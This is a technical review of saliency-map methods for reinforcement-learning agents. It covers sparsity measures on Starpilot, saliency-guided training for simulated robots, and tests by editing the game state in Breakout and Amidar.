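| Distribution of gradient sizes | Sparsity at 0.05 | Sparsity at 0.1 | Sparsity at 0.2 | Gini index |
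|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Exponential | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Log-normal, σ = 1 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Log-normal, σ = 1.5 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.71 |

Moving the threshold from 0.1 to 0.2 changes most of these values by more than 0.10, the difference between Impoola's masks at 64 and 112 pixels. Because the size of the change differs between maps, the choice of threshold can also reverse which map is sparser. Suppose that, after scaling, map A has 90% of its pixels at 0.08 and the rest at 1, while map B has 70% at 0.02 and the rest at 1. At a threshold of 0.1, A is sparser, with a sparsity of 0.90 against B's 0.70. At 0.05, A's sparsity is 0 and B's is still 0.70.

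If a mask keeps a fixed share of the pixels, such as the top 5%, no threshold value has to be chosen, but every agent's mask would then have the same sparsity, so sparsity could not be reported as a result.

### Other definitions of sparsity

*Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008) described the same problem earlier in signal processing. It compared fifteen measures of how far a few large values dominate a list, including a count of the values below a fixed threshold. Hurley and Rickard called the count's dependence on the threshold "undesirable", because the count means little unless the threshold is well chosen. Mask sparsity improves on this by setting the threshold to a fraction of each map's 99th percentile, so rescaling a map has no effect, but someone still has to choose the fraction.

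Hurley and Rickard tested the measures against six criteria that they borrowed partly from the study of wealth. Moving wealth from a rich person to a poorer one should lower sparsity, for instance, and making one person ever richer should raise it. Of the fifteen measures, only the Gini index met all six. For gradient sizes sorted from the smallest, M₍₁₎, to the largest, M₍ₙ₎, the index is

G = 1 − 2 Σ_k (M₍ₖ₎ / Σ_j M_j) (N − k + ½)/N,

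where N is the number of pixels. It is 0 when all the values are equal and approaches 1 when a single pixel in a large image holds the entire total.

Mask sparsity fails the criterion about the ever richer person. In the earlier example, where the small object covers 0.5% of the frame and has a gradient of 100 against a background of 1, the Gini index is 0.33. If the object's gradient rises to 10,000, the index rises to 0.98, but mask sparsity remains 0 because the 99th percentile still lies in the background. However, a few extreme pixels can dominate the Gini index, which is the problem that percentile scaling was meant to solve. Neither measure depends on the positions of the pixels. Hurley and Rickard require this independence from position of every measure of sparsity, so no measure that meets their definition can establish that a map is localised.

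*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024), a comparison of explanation methods, uses the Gini index, which it calls "sparseness", and two alternatives. "Complexity" is the entropy of the map, which is highest when all pixels have equal values. "Effective complexity" is the number of pixels above a threshold, which makes it the closest of the three to mask sparsity. Where every method scored nearly the same on a metric, the researchers adjusted that metric's parameters for the dataset before ranking the methods. A threshold that suits one set of images may not suit another, and the same could be true of different resolutions.

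### Sparser and more faithful

None of these measures shows whether a map is correct. *GANMEX* (2020) argues that sparser maps are more likely to be correct when they explain why a classifier chose one class over another, because they should mark only the features that distinguish the two. The same reasoning could apply to a policy choosing between two moves. However, the researchers suspected that one method in the study produced sparse maps for the wrong reason. It measured contributions relative to a black image and appeared to hide some key features.

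*On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which examines classifiers of satellite and aerial images, warns that the Gini index penalises evenly spread explanations even when they are accurate. A class such as forest may well depend on the whole image. If the value of a Starpilot position depends on everything in view, a diffuse value map is correct and a sparser one would be worse.

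*Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) proposes that training a classifier to withstand small input changes chosen to cause errors makes its attributions sparser while keeping its accuracy similar. If so, two networks can perform the same task about equally well but differ in sparsity. The difference in architecture between Impala and Impoola might have a similar effect.

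Tidier maps can be hardly more faithful by some standards. Myana and colleagues developed a method that reduces noise in integrated gradients for image classifiers. Compared with the next-best method, it improved the maps' overlap with objects by about 24% and their stability under small changes to the image by a factor of about 47, but its average lead on insertion and deletion tests was only 0.44%. It is therefore better to report sparsity alongside other measures, as *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) does by combining the Gini index with tests of stability and faithfulness.

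### Checks for the Starpilot masks

Several checks would need no new training. The easiest is to recalculate each agent's sparsity at thresholds from, say, 0.02 to 0.5 and plot it against the threshold. If Impoola's curve at 112 pixels stays above its curve at 64 pixels across that range, the finding does not depend on the choice of 0.1.

The program could reduce the effect of pixel size by averaging each map over blocks before measuring it. *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (2026) similarly measures the entropy and Gini index of attribution maps at several spatial scales. All five resolutions in the Starpilot study are multiples of 16, so blocks of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 pixels a side would turn every map into a 16 by 16 grid. An outline one pixel thick would then no longer seem sparser just because the pixels were smaller. If sparsity still rose with resolution after this step, that would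 be better evidence that the gradient covers less of the scene.

Measuring mask sparsity in an untrained network would show how much of it comes from the architecture. This applies the idea behind the randomisation test to sparsity instead of the saliency map's appearance. If the sparsity of Impoola with random weights also rises by about 0.10 between 64 and 112 pixels, training contributes little to the effect. If it stays flat, the geometric explanation becomes much less likely.

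Trumpp and colleagues chose Starpilot because higher resolution produced a substantial gain there, while the gains in Coinrun, Chaser and Jumper were modest. If focused attention causes the improvement, sparsity should rise less in those three games than in Starpilot. A similar rise in all sixteen games would suggest that higher resolution increases sparsity whether or not the agent benefits.

Sparsity does not measure whether the kept pixels lie on enemies and projectiles. The game program can help to check this because it determines where to draw every object. If a mask kept 28% of the image at random, it would include about 28% of the enemies' pixels, so only a higher share would indicate a preference for enemies. At 112 pixels, the share expected at random is about 18%. Comparing the actual share with the random one at each resolution would test the claim of better localisation more directly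 than sparsity can.

The most informative check would be to cover the discarded pixels and see whether the agent still chooses the same actions. If the policy relies on the small region kept at 112 pixels, replacing the other 82% of the image with plain background should change its action probabilities very little, and much less than covering an equally large random selection of pixels. A fair comparison between resolutions would need masks that keep the same share of the scene, since it is easier to preserve the agent's actions with 28% of the image than with 18%. The result would also depend on what replaces the pixels, as it did in the insertion tests of Huber and colleagues. Starpilot can draw the same background without the objects, which would be a natural replacement.

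## Simulated robots: masks used to train the agent

Trumpp and colleagues used binary masks only to analyse finished agents. Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues (2022), in *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning*, applied masks during training. They wanted a simulated robot to keep working when the scenery behind it changes, so they reasoned that its controller should depend only on the pixels that matter for its decisions. The resulting agents performed much better with new scenery. Their saliency maps also look much cleaner, but that is weaker evidence than it seems, because the training itself shapes the maps.

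### Two additional losses

The method, saliency-guided Q-networks (SGQN), works with any agent that learns Q-values. Bertoin and colleagues added it to soft actor-critic (SAC), a common algorithm for continuous actions such as the forces at a robot's joints. An encoder f turns three stacked colour frames of 84 by 84 pixels into a list of features. One head uses these features to estimate Q(x, a), and another uses them to choose the action.

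During training, the program computes an attribution map of Q(x, a) by guided backpropagation and turns it into a mask M_ρ, which is 1 at the pixels with the highest values and 0 elsewhere. The number ρ is a quantile, so ρ = 0.95 keeps the top 5%. Multiplying the image by the mask, written x ⊙ M_ρ, leaves the kept pixels unchanged and turns the rest black. The consistency loss compares the Q-values of the full and masked images:

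L_C = E[(Q(f(x), a) − Q(f(x ⊙ M_ρ), a))²],

where E is the average over observations and actions from the agent's experience. If the full image gives a Q-value of 80 and the masked image gives 74, the loss is 36. The program adds λL_C to the usual training loss for Q-values, where λ is a fixed weight. The usual loss remains necessary because a network that gave every image the same Q-value would have a consistency loss of zero.

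The prediction loss uses an altered image τ(x), which in the main experiments is the original blended with a random photograph. An extra network P receives the features of the altered image and tries to reconstruct the mask of the original:

L_P = E[BCE(P(f(τ(x)), a), M_ρ(x, a))].

BCE is the binary cross-entropy, a standard penalty for wrong probabilities. For a kept pixel, the penalty is 0.11 if P gives a probability of 0.9 that the pixel is kept, and 2.30 if P gives 0.1. This loss also trains the encoder to preserve information about where the important pixels are, despite the photograph.

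Bertoin and colleagues describe the two losses as forming a "virtuous circle". The consistency loss sharpens the maps, which gives the prediction loss cleaner masks as targets. The prediction loss then improves the features, which improves the maps further.

### A mask of fixed size

The tasks come from a standard set of simulated robots. In two, a two-legged walker has to walk or stand. In the others, the agent spins an object with a finger, catches a ball in a cup or balances a pole on a cart. Bertoin and colleagues set ρ to 0.95 for both walker tasks and the finger, which keeps about 353 of the 7,056 pixels in a frame. For the cup and the cart, where the moving parts fill less of the picture, they used 0.98, which keeps about 141.

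They chose these values in a "quick visual search" of example masks. With 0.95 instead of 0.98, the cart's score on the hardest backgrounds fell from 569 to 457, while the cup's barely changed (789 against 782).

In Starpilot, mask sparsity had to be measured because the number of pixels above the threshold could vary. A quantile mask has sparsity ρ in every frame and for every network. The example below compares the two kinds of mask on maps of ten pixels. The quantile mask uses ρ = 0.8, so it keeps the two highest values. The fixed-threshold mask keeps every pixel above a tenth of the map's maximum.

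| Map | Pixel values | Quantile mask keeps | Fixed-threshold mask keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small object | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 9, 10, 0, 0, 0 | pixels 6 and 7 | pixels 6 and 7 |
| Large object | 7, 8, 9, 10, 8, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | pixels 3 and 4 | pixels 1 to 5 |
| Noise | 0.5, 0.9, 0.3, 0.7, 0.2, 0.6, 0.8, 0.4, 1.0, 0.3 | pixels 2 and 9 | all ten pixels |

The quantile mask selects two pixels even from noise, and its size does not show that they are meaningless. For the large object, it keeps two pixels and discards three others that matter nearly as much. The fixed-threshold mask at least distinguishes the three cases, with a sparsity of 0.8 for the small object, 0.5 for the large one and 0 for the noise.

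Bertoin and colleagues argue that the first maps are likely to look random, because the network's weights are random, and that the mask therefore begins as a random sample of the image. Keeping a random 5% of the pixels leaves about one in every block four or five pixels wide. Neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so this is often enough to see where a limb is, and the network can start learning before the masks mark anything important.

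### Scores on unfamiliar backgrounds

All the agents trained for 500,000 steps in front of one fixed background. Bertoin and colleagues then tested them with videos in the background. In the harder version, "video hard", the videos also replaced the ground and the robot's shadow. An episode's score can reach about 1,000. The strongest competitors, SVEA and SODA, both train on altered images. SVEA learns Q-values from them, and SODA trains the encoder to give similar features to an image and its altered version.

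| Task | Quantile ρ | Best other method, "video hard" | SGQN, "video hard" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 0.95 | 385 (SVEA) | 739 |
| Walker, standing | 0.95 | 747 (SVEA) | 851 |
| Finger spinning an object | 0.95 | 309 (SODA) | 822 |
| Ball in cup | 0.98 | 498 (SVEA) | 782 |
| Pole on a cart | 0.98 | 403 (SODA) | 544 |
| Average | | 468 (SVEA) | 748 |

SGQN had the best average on this benchmark in 2022. To find the source of the gain, Bertoin and colleagues also trained agents with only one of the two losses. The last column below is the score on the hardest backgrounds divided by the score in the training scenery.

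| Agent | Training scenery | "Video hard" | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC alone | 543 | 126 | 23% |
| SAC with the consistency loss | 781 | 362 | 46% |
| SAC with the prediction loss | 940 | 375 | 40% |
| SAC with both (SGQN) | 938 | 747 | 80% |

Used separately, the two losses add 236 and 249 points. If those gains added up, the combined agent would score 611. It scores 747, which supports the idea that the losses reinforce each other.

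The prediction loss on its own scored slightly less than SODA, which reached 430 using the same kind of blended photographs, so some of the loss's benefit may come from the photographs rather than the saliency mask. The consistency loss uses no photographs, so its improvement over plain SAC is better evidence that masking itself helps. An agent trained with both SVEA and SODA averaged only 401, so combining two methods that use altered images does not by itself explain the full result.

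Bertoin and colleagues also tested SGQN on simulated robot arms, with new colours and textures on the table and background. It had the best average score in both tasks, reaching for a target and putting a peg in a box. But in one of the three test settings for the peg task it scored −72.0, below every other method, including plain SAC at −59.6. Their only explanation was that this setting's colours and textures were difficult.

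### What the sharp maps prove

In the published examples, the other agents' masks include pixels scattered across the background, while SGQN's lie on the robot. Bertoin and colleagues take this difference as a sign that SGQN generalises better. But the consistency loss trains the Q-value to depend on a small set of pixels, whose size the researchers chose by eye, and the prediction loss trains the encoder to recover that set under new scenery. A sharp map on the robot therefore mainly confirms that the training worked. It would be much stronger evidence of generalisation in an agent trained without maps.

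The scores are evidence separate from the maps. Replacing the background is an intervention, and an agent that keeps 80% of its score must depend on the background less than one that keeps 23%. The remaining loss does not prove that SGQN still relies on irrelevant scenery, because the harder test also removes the ground and shadow, which may help an agent judge the robot's position. The scores also do not confirm the maps in detail. They do not show whether the agent uses the walker's feet or its torso, and they measure the policy head's actions, whereas the maps describe the Q-value.

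Measuring the consistency loss on new images would be a more direct test. A small loss would mean that the kept pixels are enough to reproduce the Q-value. Bertoin and colleagues report scores and example maps, but not this loss on unfamiliar backgrounds. Even a small loss would need careful interpretation, because the program computes the mask from the full image. The outline of the kept region can reveal the robot's pose, so the network might use the shape of the mask as well as the pixels inside it.

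The output of the extra network P needs similar caution. After training, P predicts the mask in the same forward pass that selects the action, which Bertoin and colleagues present as an explanation that requires no extra computation. But P was trained to reproduce the original mask even when the scenery was altered. It could still outline the robot on a new background even if that background had changed the Q-value.

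Bertoin and colleagues recognised part of this problem. They cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, so they also compared the agents using guided Grad-CAM and occlusion. SGQN's maps again lay mostly on the robot. Guided Grad-CAM is a weak check because it includes the guided backpropagation map used in training. Occlusion is more independent because it uses no gradients, but the comparison consists of example pictures from two tasks.

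The method uses guided backpropagation, whose maps can resemble the input image even when the network's weights are random, as the randomisation test showed. The first masks may therefore follow visible outlines, including the robot's, instead of being the random samples that Bertoin and colleagues describe. If so, the method might succeed partly because it teaches the agent to rely on prominent shapes, whether or not the map reflects how the network computes its Q-value. The improvement in scores would still be real, but it would no longer support the maps as explanations. Training one agent with masks from an edge detector and another with random masks of the same size would help to test this.

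### Training gradients to match blur maps

Four months before SGQN, Xing, Nagata and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Distillation with Selective Input Gradient Regularization for Efficient Interpretability*, trained policies to have cleaner gradient maps. They used gradient maps because they are fast to compute. In a driving simulator that supplied a new image every 0.05 seconds, a gradient map took 0.0021 seconds and a blur map took 0.97 seconds, but the gradient maps were noisy.

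Their method, gradient-regularised distillation, starts with a trained policy π₀ and teaches a new policy π to imitate it. In simplified form, the loss is

L = (1/N) Σᵢ [Bᵢ ≤ 0.1] Gᵢ + α KL(π₀ ‖ π).

B is the blur map of the original policy and G is the gradient map of the new one, each divided by its maximum. The square bracket is 1 if the blur saliency at pixel i is at most 0.1 and 0 otherwise, so the loss penalises gradients only where blurring had little effect. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the action probabilities of the two policies differ, and α sets its weight. Because the threshold is fixed, the number of penalised pixels varies from frame to frame, unlike in SGQN.

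Before scaling, the gradient map is |Σ_a π(a|x) ∂π(a|x)/∂xᵢ|, which is half the absolute derivative of the sum of the squared action probabilities. With two actions, one of which has probability p, it reduces to |(2p − 1) ∂p/∂xᵢ|. This is zero at every pixel when p = 0.5, even at a pixel where a small change would make one action more likely than the other. The map therefore shows which pixels make the action probabilities more or less concentrated, not which pixels favour one action over another.

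Xing and colleagues evaluated the maps on 10,000 images of a small grid world in which a red agent must fetch a green object. They counted pixels on the agent and target as important and pixels on empty tiles as unimportant. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen important pixel has higher saliency than a randomly chosen unimportant one. It is 0.5 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one.

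| Map | Important saliency | Unimportant saliency | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, original policy | 56.04 | 278.10 | 0.840 |
| Guided backpropagation, original policy | 82.84 | 35.67 | 0.993 |
| Blurring, original policy | 86.11 | 77.81 | 0.989 |
| Plain gradient, new policy | 72.52 | 0.00 | 0.997 |

This result is almost entirely circular. Blurring changes a uniform tile only near an object, so training penalised the new policy's gradients on most of the empty tiles. The test then counted gradients on empty tiles as errors, so the score of 0.00 shows that the policy met its training target. Guided backpropagation reached 0.993 without any retraining, which suggests that merely tracing objects could also score well on this test.

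The new maps are still true derivatives, so they correctly show that the new policy barely responds to small changes in the empty tiles. They do not explain the original policy, which had different gradients.

As with SGQN, the stronger evidence comes from changing the input. Xing and colleagues tested the policies against four kinds of adversarial attack, which make small changes to an image to mislead a network. In both the grid world and the driving simulator, the new policies withstood the attacks much better than the originals. Imitation without the gradient penalty helped only slightly. The new policies also performed about as well as the originals in normal use.

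### Scoring the attended region

Sun, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, noted that SGQN's consistency loss masks only original images. Their method, SCPL, masks altered images as well. For an image x, its altered version x′ and their masks M and M′, the loss for the Q-values is

(Q(x) − y)² + (Q(x′) − y)² + λ[(Q(x ⊙ M) − Q(x))² + (Q(x′ ⊙ M′) − Q(x′))²],

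where y is the usual training target, λ is 0.5, and the action is left out of the notation. Other losses train the encoder to predict the next observation's features and the reward, and keep the policy's action probabilities similar for x and x′. SCPL also uses quantile masks, with ρ = 0.9 for the walker and 0.95 for the other tasks, again chosen by visual search.

Earlier studies had mostly shown example maps, but Sun and colleagues also measured how well each agent's attended region matched the task-relevant pixels on the hardest backgrounds. They used AUC and the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of selected pixels that are relevant) and recall (the share of relevant pixels that are selected).

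| Agent | Average score, "video hard" | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVEA | 467 | 0.833 | 0.462 |
| SGQN | 747 | 0.862 | 0.463 |
| SCPL | 853 | 0.908 | 0.566 |

SCPL leads on every measure. SGQN scored 280 points higher than SVEA, but their F1 values are practically the same. Overlap with the relevant pixels, at least as F1 measures it, therefore cannot explain SGQN's higher score.

The quantile can also limit F1. If the robot fills 10% of the picture and the mask keeps 5%, recall is at most 0.5 and F1 at most 0.67, however well the agent has learned. The measure also depends on people knowing which pixels a good controller should use. Bertoin and colleagues concede that attribution maps reflect a human idea of how such a controller ought to work.

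The two groups also disagree about SGQN's maps. Bertoin and colleagues described them as precisely located on the important information in the hardest setting. Sun and colleagues found that, in the same setting, SGQN's maps highlighted the crucial areas in the newest frame but not consistently across all three stacked frames, an inconsistency that a published map of one frame would not show.

The scores are again better evidence for the training method. With the loss above but without the other additions, the agent averaged 733. SVEA, which also learns Q-values from original and altered images but has no masks, averaged 467, so the masks probably account for much of the difference. In a driving simulator, SCPL drove 69% farther on average than SGQN, the next best method, in weather not seen in training. SGQN's advantage was less consistent, since it averaged slightly less than SVEA (42.0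 against 46.7) on robot-arm tasks with complex images on the table.

### Masks without a task

In April 2026, several of the same researchers extended the idea to agents that train before anyone has specified a task. *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* describes their method, SRCP. From recordings without rewards, the agent learns a range of skills, each identified by a list of numbers, z. Later, a small set of examples with rewards determines which z suits a new task.

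The value used for the gradient comes from successor features, ψ, which predict the discounted sum of certain features of future observations. The product Q = ψ·z is the value of future observations under the preferences that z describes. The program differentiates this Q with respect to the image and keeps the highest-ranked pixels. The network must then predict the next observation's features from the masked image and the action, and predict the action from the masked image and those features. A weight β sets the importance of these predictions relative to the same predictions from full images.

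The table gives SRCP's average scores on four simulated robots, with four tasks and four sets of recordings for each.

| Robot | Best other method | SRCP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 401 | 453 | 13% |
| Four-legged robot | 266 | 355 | 33% |
| Cheetah | 454 | 543 | 20% |
| Jaco arm | 40 | 41 | about 3% |

The paper's text gives 11% for the cheetah, but its averages imply 20%. In another experiment on one set of recordings, removing the saliency-guided encoder lowered the averages from 439 to 345 for the walker, from 485 to 352 for the four-legged robot and from 50 to 44 for the arm. The cheetah's average hardly changed (602 against 600).

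The only evidence about the maps themselves is pictures, in which SRCP's highlights lie on the robot more often than those of other methods. Because SRCP, like SGQN, used such maps in training, the pictures alone are weak evidence. In a separate test of the encoder, the researchers froze it and trained a single linear layer to predict the walker's physical state from its features. The error was lower than with the encoders of two other methods. This shows that SRCP's features contain more accessible information about the robot's state, but not that the maps correctly mark where that information came from.

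Varying β gives the clearest measure of how much the masks contribute, because the rest of the method stays the same. On the walker, the average score was 341 without the masked predictions (β = 0), 373 at β = 0.2, 439 at β = 0.5 and 396 at β = 1. Strengthening the saliency guidance from β = 0.5 to β = 1 therefore lowered the score. The researchers suggest that too much focus on the salient regions makes the network miss other information about how the robot moves.

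## Breakout and Amidar: claims tested by changing the game

For the simulated robots, changing the scenery gave better evidence than the saliency maps did. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Akanksha Atrey, Kaleigh Clary and David Jensen had already argued that claims based on saliency maps need tests of this kind. They surveyed what researchers had concluded from maps of Atari agents, then tested three such conclusions by changing the state of the game.

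### The survey

Atrey and colleagues examined 90 papers that cited one of four kinds of saliency map, and found 46 claims about agents in 11 of them. All 46 claims were based on interpreting the bright areas as the agent's focus, and 40 also explained its behaviour. Only three were accompanied by a further experiment.

| Kind of map | Claims | Claims that explain behaviour | Claims with an experiment |
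|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| Perturbation, such as blurring | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Object | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Attention | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 46 | 40 | 3 |

An object map covers one whole object at a time with the background colour and records how much the Q-values change.

Seventeen of the 21 gradient claims come from a single 2018 paper by Yang and colleagues, so the 21 are not independent cases. Yang and colleagues used binary masks and called the highlighted areas the agent's "gazes". In Enduro, for example, one gaze moved from the cars to the counter when 13 cars were left to overtake, and they wrote that the agent "celebrates" in advance. Wang and colleagues' claim about Enduro is one of the other four.

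The three tested claims needed only simple tests. Annasamy and Sycara (2019) suspected from their maps that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, so they added a pellet beside its usual route, and the agent did not eat it. They also inverted the triangular formation of ships in Space Invaders. The agent kept shooting from the left, as before, and failed to clear them. Rupprecht and colleagues (2018) suspected that a Seaquest agent had not learned to surface for oxygen, so they watched it play more games and found that it died mainly of suffocation.

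### Three faults and a stricter form of claim

Atrey and colleagues found three common faults, one of which is subjectivity. A saliency map does not measure an idea such as "aiming", so viewers must decide for themselves whether they see it.

Another is that some claims are unfalsifiable, meaning that no observation could prove them wrong. Their example is the statement that a Seaquest agent notices a diver but has "misunderstood" it as an enemy. This is hard to test as worded, but it can be taken to mean that replacing a diver with an enemy in the same place should hardly change the agent's action probabilities.

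The remaining fault is cognitive bias. People learn a game by identifying objects and working out how they affect one another. They then tend to assume that a bright patch over a ball means the network represents a ball, and that several bright patches together mean it has a plan.

To make claims testable, Atrey and colleagues recommend a fixed form:

{concepts X} are salient ⇒ the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}.

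The Enduro claim would become that nearby cars are salient, so the agent has learned to recognise an imminent collision and steers away as a result. A researcher can then move a nearby car and check whether the saliency follows it and whether the agent steers differently.

### Editing pixels and editing the game

A game program keeps a hidden state, such as the position of the ball and the list of remaining bricks, and draws the screen from it. Saliency methods alter the pixels without changing that state. This usually produces an image the game could never draw, such as a Breakout screen with one blurred patch.

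A saliency map can mislead about a moving object because a gradient treats each pixel separately, while movement changes several pixels at once. Suppose an output has a derivative of 3 both at a pixel on the left edge of a ball and at the dark pixel just beyond its right edge. The map is bright at both pixels, so the ball looks important. But if the ball moves one pixel to the right, the first pixel darkens by 1 and the second brightens by 1, so the estimated change in the output is −3 + 3 = 0.

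Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change:

- A distortion changes the pixels but not the game state. Blurring is an example.
- A semantics-preserving change alters the game state but keeps the idea under test, as when a mirrored wall of bricks still contains a tunnel.
- A "fat-hand" change alters the idea under test along with the state, for example by moving the player somewhere else entirely.

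They made their changes in Toybox, a set of Atari games rewritten for experiments (Tosch, Clary and colleagues, *Toybox*, 2019). A program can pause one of these games, edit its state and let play continue.

A network without memory gives the same output for the same frame, whether an edited game drew it or someone painted it. Atrey and colleagues accept that their Breakout changes could be made by painting the frame. In practice, editing the game is useful because it guarantees a frame that the game can draw and lets the researcher see how the agent plays on from there. But that frame may be unlike anything the agent met in training.

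### Breakout: moving the tunnel

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. Clearing a whole column opens a tunnel to the space above the wall, where the ball can destroy many bricks quickly. Agents often end up doing this, and researchers have described it as a strategy. Greydanus and colleagues saw that blur maps highlighted the tunnel and wrote of a "tunneling mode".

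In the recommended form, the claim is that bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly complete tunnel and therefore moves the paddle to hit the ball towards it. Atrey and colleagues trained an actor-critic agent and shifted the wall sideways, expecting the saliency to move with the tunnel. The saliency weakened when the wall moved left and strengthened when it moved right. Because the paddle was on the right in this frame, they also tried moving the ball and paddle to the far left along with the bricks, but the saliency around the tunnel still did not match the original. They concluded that this saliency depends heavily on the tunnel's location, and that seeing a bright patch after a tunnel forms is not enough to establish that the tunnel caused it.

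An agent's gradients can change with the picture even when its learned representation is fixed. The two-pixel agent described earlier has fixed weights, but its map is bright at one observation and black at another. The argument is therefore wrong to assume that a fixed representation should keep the same relation to saliency when the picture changes. An agent could recognise tunnels everywhere and still have different gradients on the left and right.

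A network also need not treat mirrored boards alike. Its later layers have separate weights for each part of the screen, and training rewards symmetry only if the agent sees both versions often enough. An agent that usually opens its tunnel on one side could have learned to aim only there. The test is therefore evidence against the agent having a general concept of a tunnel, but not against it having learned to aim at one place.

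Tosch and colleagues tested aiming through the agent's behaviour instead. For each brick, they removed all the others in its column, so that one hit would complete a tunnel, and counted the steps the agent took to hit it. The medians ranged from 17 to 400. The agent cleared one central column very quickly and the column to its left somewhat more slowly, but most other bricks took about equally long. Tosch and colleagues saw it hit the ball to predictable places whatever the board looked like. Their agent was trained with a different algorithm from Atrey and colleagues' agent, so the result does not settle what the latter had learned. The test is still better evidence about aiming than a saliency map, because it measures where the ball goes.

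The Breakout example also provides little evidence about gradient maps in particular, because the paper introduces it with blur maps and reports gradient results only for Amidar.

### Amidar: altering the displayed score

In Amidar, which resembles Pac-Man, the player has to cover a network of passages while avoiding five enemies. Atrey and colleagues noticed that the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. They hypothesized that the agent uses the score to guide its movement around the board, and so takes similar paths from game to game. This is plausible because Amidar is deterministic, so the same moves always lead to the same score at the same point.

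They changed the displayed score in four ways:

- resetting it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps
- replacing it with a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps
- fixing it at one value for the whole game
- starting it at 3,000 and lowering it by 1 to 20 at every step

Atrey and colleagues ran 50 samples of 1,000 steps and averaged the saliency over a 25-by-15-pixel box around the score. All four changes affected the reward, usually because the agent died early, but the saliency hardly changed. They then measured how closely the change in reward tracked the change in saliency over time.

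| Change to the score | Object map | Blur map | Gradient map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to zero | 0.274 | −0.10 | 0.149 |
| Random values | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Decreasing | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

A correlation of 1 would mean the two changes rise and fall together in a straight line, and 0 would mean they have no linear relation. The main text discusses the object maps, with correlations from 0.041 to 0.274, and describes the trends for the other maps as similar, but the three methods differ even in the sign of the correlation. Gradient maps give a positive value in every case. Their highest value, 0.286, is for the fixed score, where object maps give their lowest. Even 0.286 corresponds to only about 8% of the variation.

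According to the main text, only one of the four object-map correlations was significant, but the appendix lists p-values below 0.001 for three of them. All four gradient correlations have p-values below 0.00001. These p-values match a calculation that treats each of the 1,000 steps as a separate observation. Neighbouring steps in a game are very similar, so the p-values overstate the evidence. Early deaths also tend to push the correlation upwards, because Atrey and colleagues set saliency to zero and stopped adding reward after a death, so both fell below their levels in the original game at the same time.

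They correctly conclude that saliency does not determine behaviour, but a map that stays the same while behaviour changes is not necessarily wrong. Suppose an agent's score for "left" minus its score for "right" is 4d − 2, where d is the brightness of one pixel in the score display. At d = 0.2 the difference is −1.2 and the agent goes right. At d = 0.8 it is 1.2 and the agent goes left. The gradient is 4 both times. When an output depends linearly on a pixel's brightness, changing the brightness changes the output but not the gradient shown in the map.

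Changing only the score made the agent play worse, which supports the simplest reading of the bright score display in the saliency map, that the agent's output depends on it. The reason for the drop is unclear. The agent may use the score to track its progress along a memorised route, or unfamiliar digits may disturb the network, since the score never falls or jumps randomly in normal play.

### Amidar: moving the enemies

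Atrey and colleagues watched the maps and thought enemies became more salient as they approached the player. They hypothesized that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies and so avoid them. They first recorded 1,000 frames of ordinary play and compared each enemy's saliency with its distance from the player, measured as horizontal plus vertical distance. They then moved salient enemies closer to the player and farther away. If the hypothesis is right, saliency should correlate negatively with distance.

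| Enemy | Object map, ordinary play | Gradient map, ordinary play | Object map, enemy moved | Gradient map, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.055 | −0.001 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.298 | −0.145 | 0.039 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.113 | −0.022 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.087 | −0.028 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.076 | −0.063 | 0 |

With object maps, the correlations in ordinary play have mixed signs. The value for enemy 2 is probably a misprint, because its p-value of 0.35 fits a correlation of about −0.03. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies, the correlations were all close to zero. The impression that prompted the hypothesis was therefore mostly wrong, and measuring the maps in ordinary play was enough to cast doubt on it.

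Here, however, the gradient maps show negative correlations between distance and saliency in all five tests of ordinary play, as the hypothesis predicts, and four have p-values of 0.02 or less. The correlations for blur maps are also negative but stronger, from −0.191 to −0.320. The paper's tables therefore show a weak correlation for both methods, although its text reports none. The gradient correlation is very weak, since distance accounts for at most about 2% of the variation in saliency.

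The gradient results for moved enemies don't show whether distance affects saliency, because every entry is zero, including the p-values. A regression that finds no trend should give a high p-value, so the zeros may mean that the calculation failed or that saliency was zero at every position. Atrey and colleagues take them to suggest that distance has no effect on gradient saliency, but it is safer to treat the result as missing.

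The way the enemies move may also explain the weak link with distance. Tosch and colleagues found that Amidar's enemies appear to follow fixed loops, which Toybox stores as lists of positions. If a researcher moves an enemy, it jumps back to the next position on its list. An agent trained against such enemies can survive by memorising a safe route, without judging distances. To test this, Tosch and colleagues changed how the enemies move, for example by making them chase the player on sight. When the enemies also started close by and the agent could not jump over them, it died quickly under every movement rule except the one it had trained with. On a memorised route, the score would also indicate roughly where the enemies are, which fits the agent's dependence on the score display.

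### Which conclusions survive

The three tests count against the explanations about tunnels or dangerous enemies that were inferred from the gradient map. None of them contradicts the map as a measure of local sensitivity. A test would do that only if it changed a few pixels slightly and the output did not respond as the derivative predicted.

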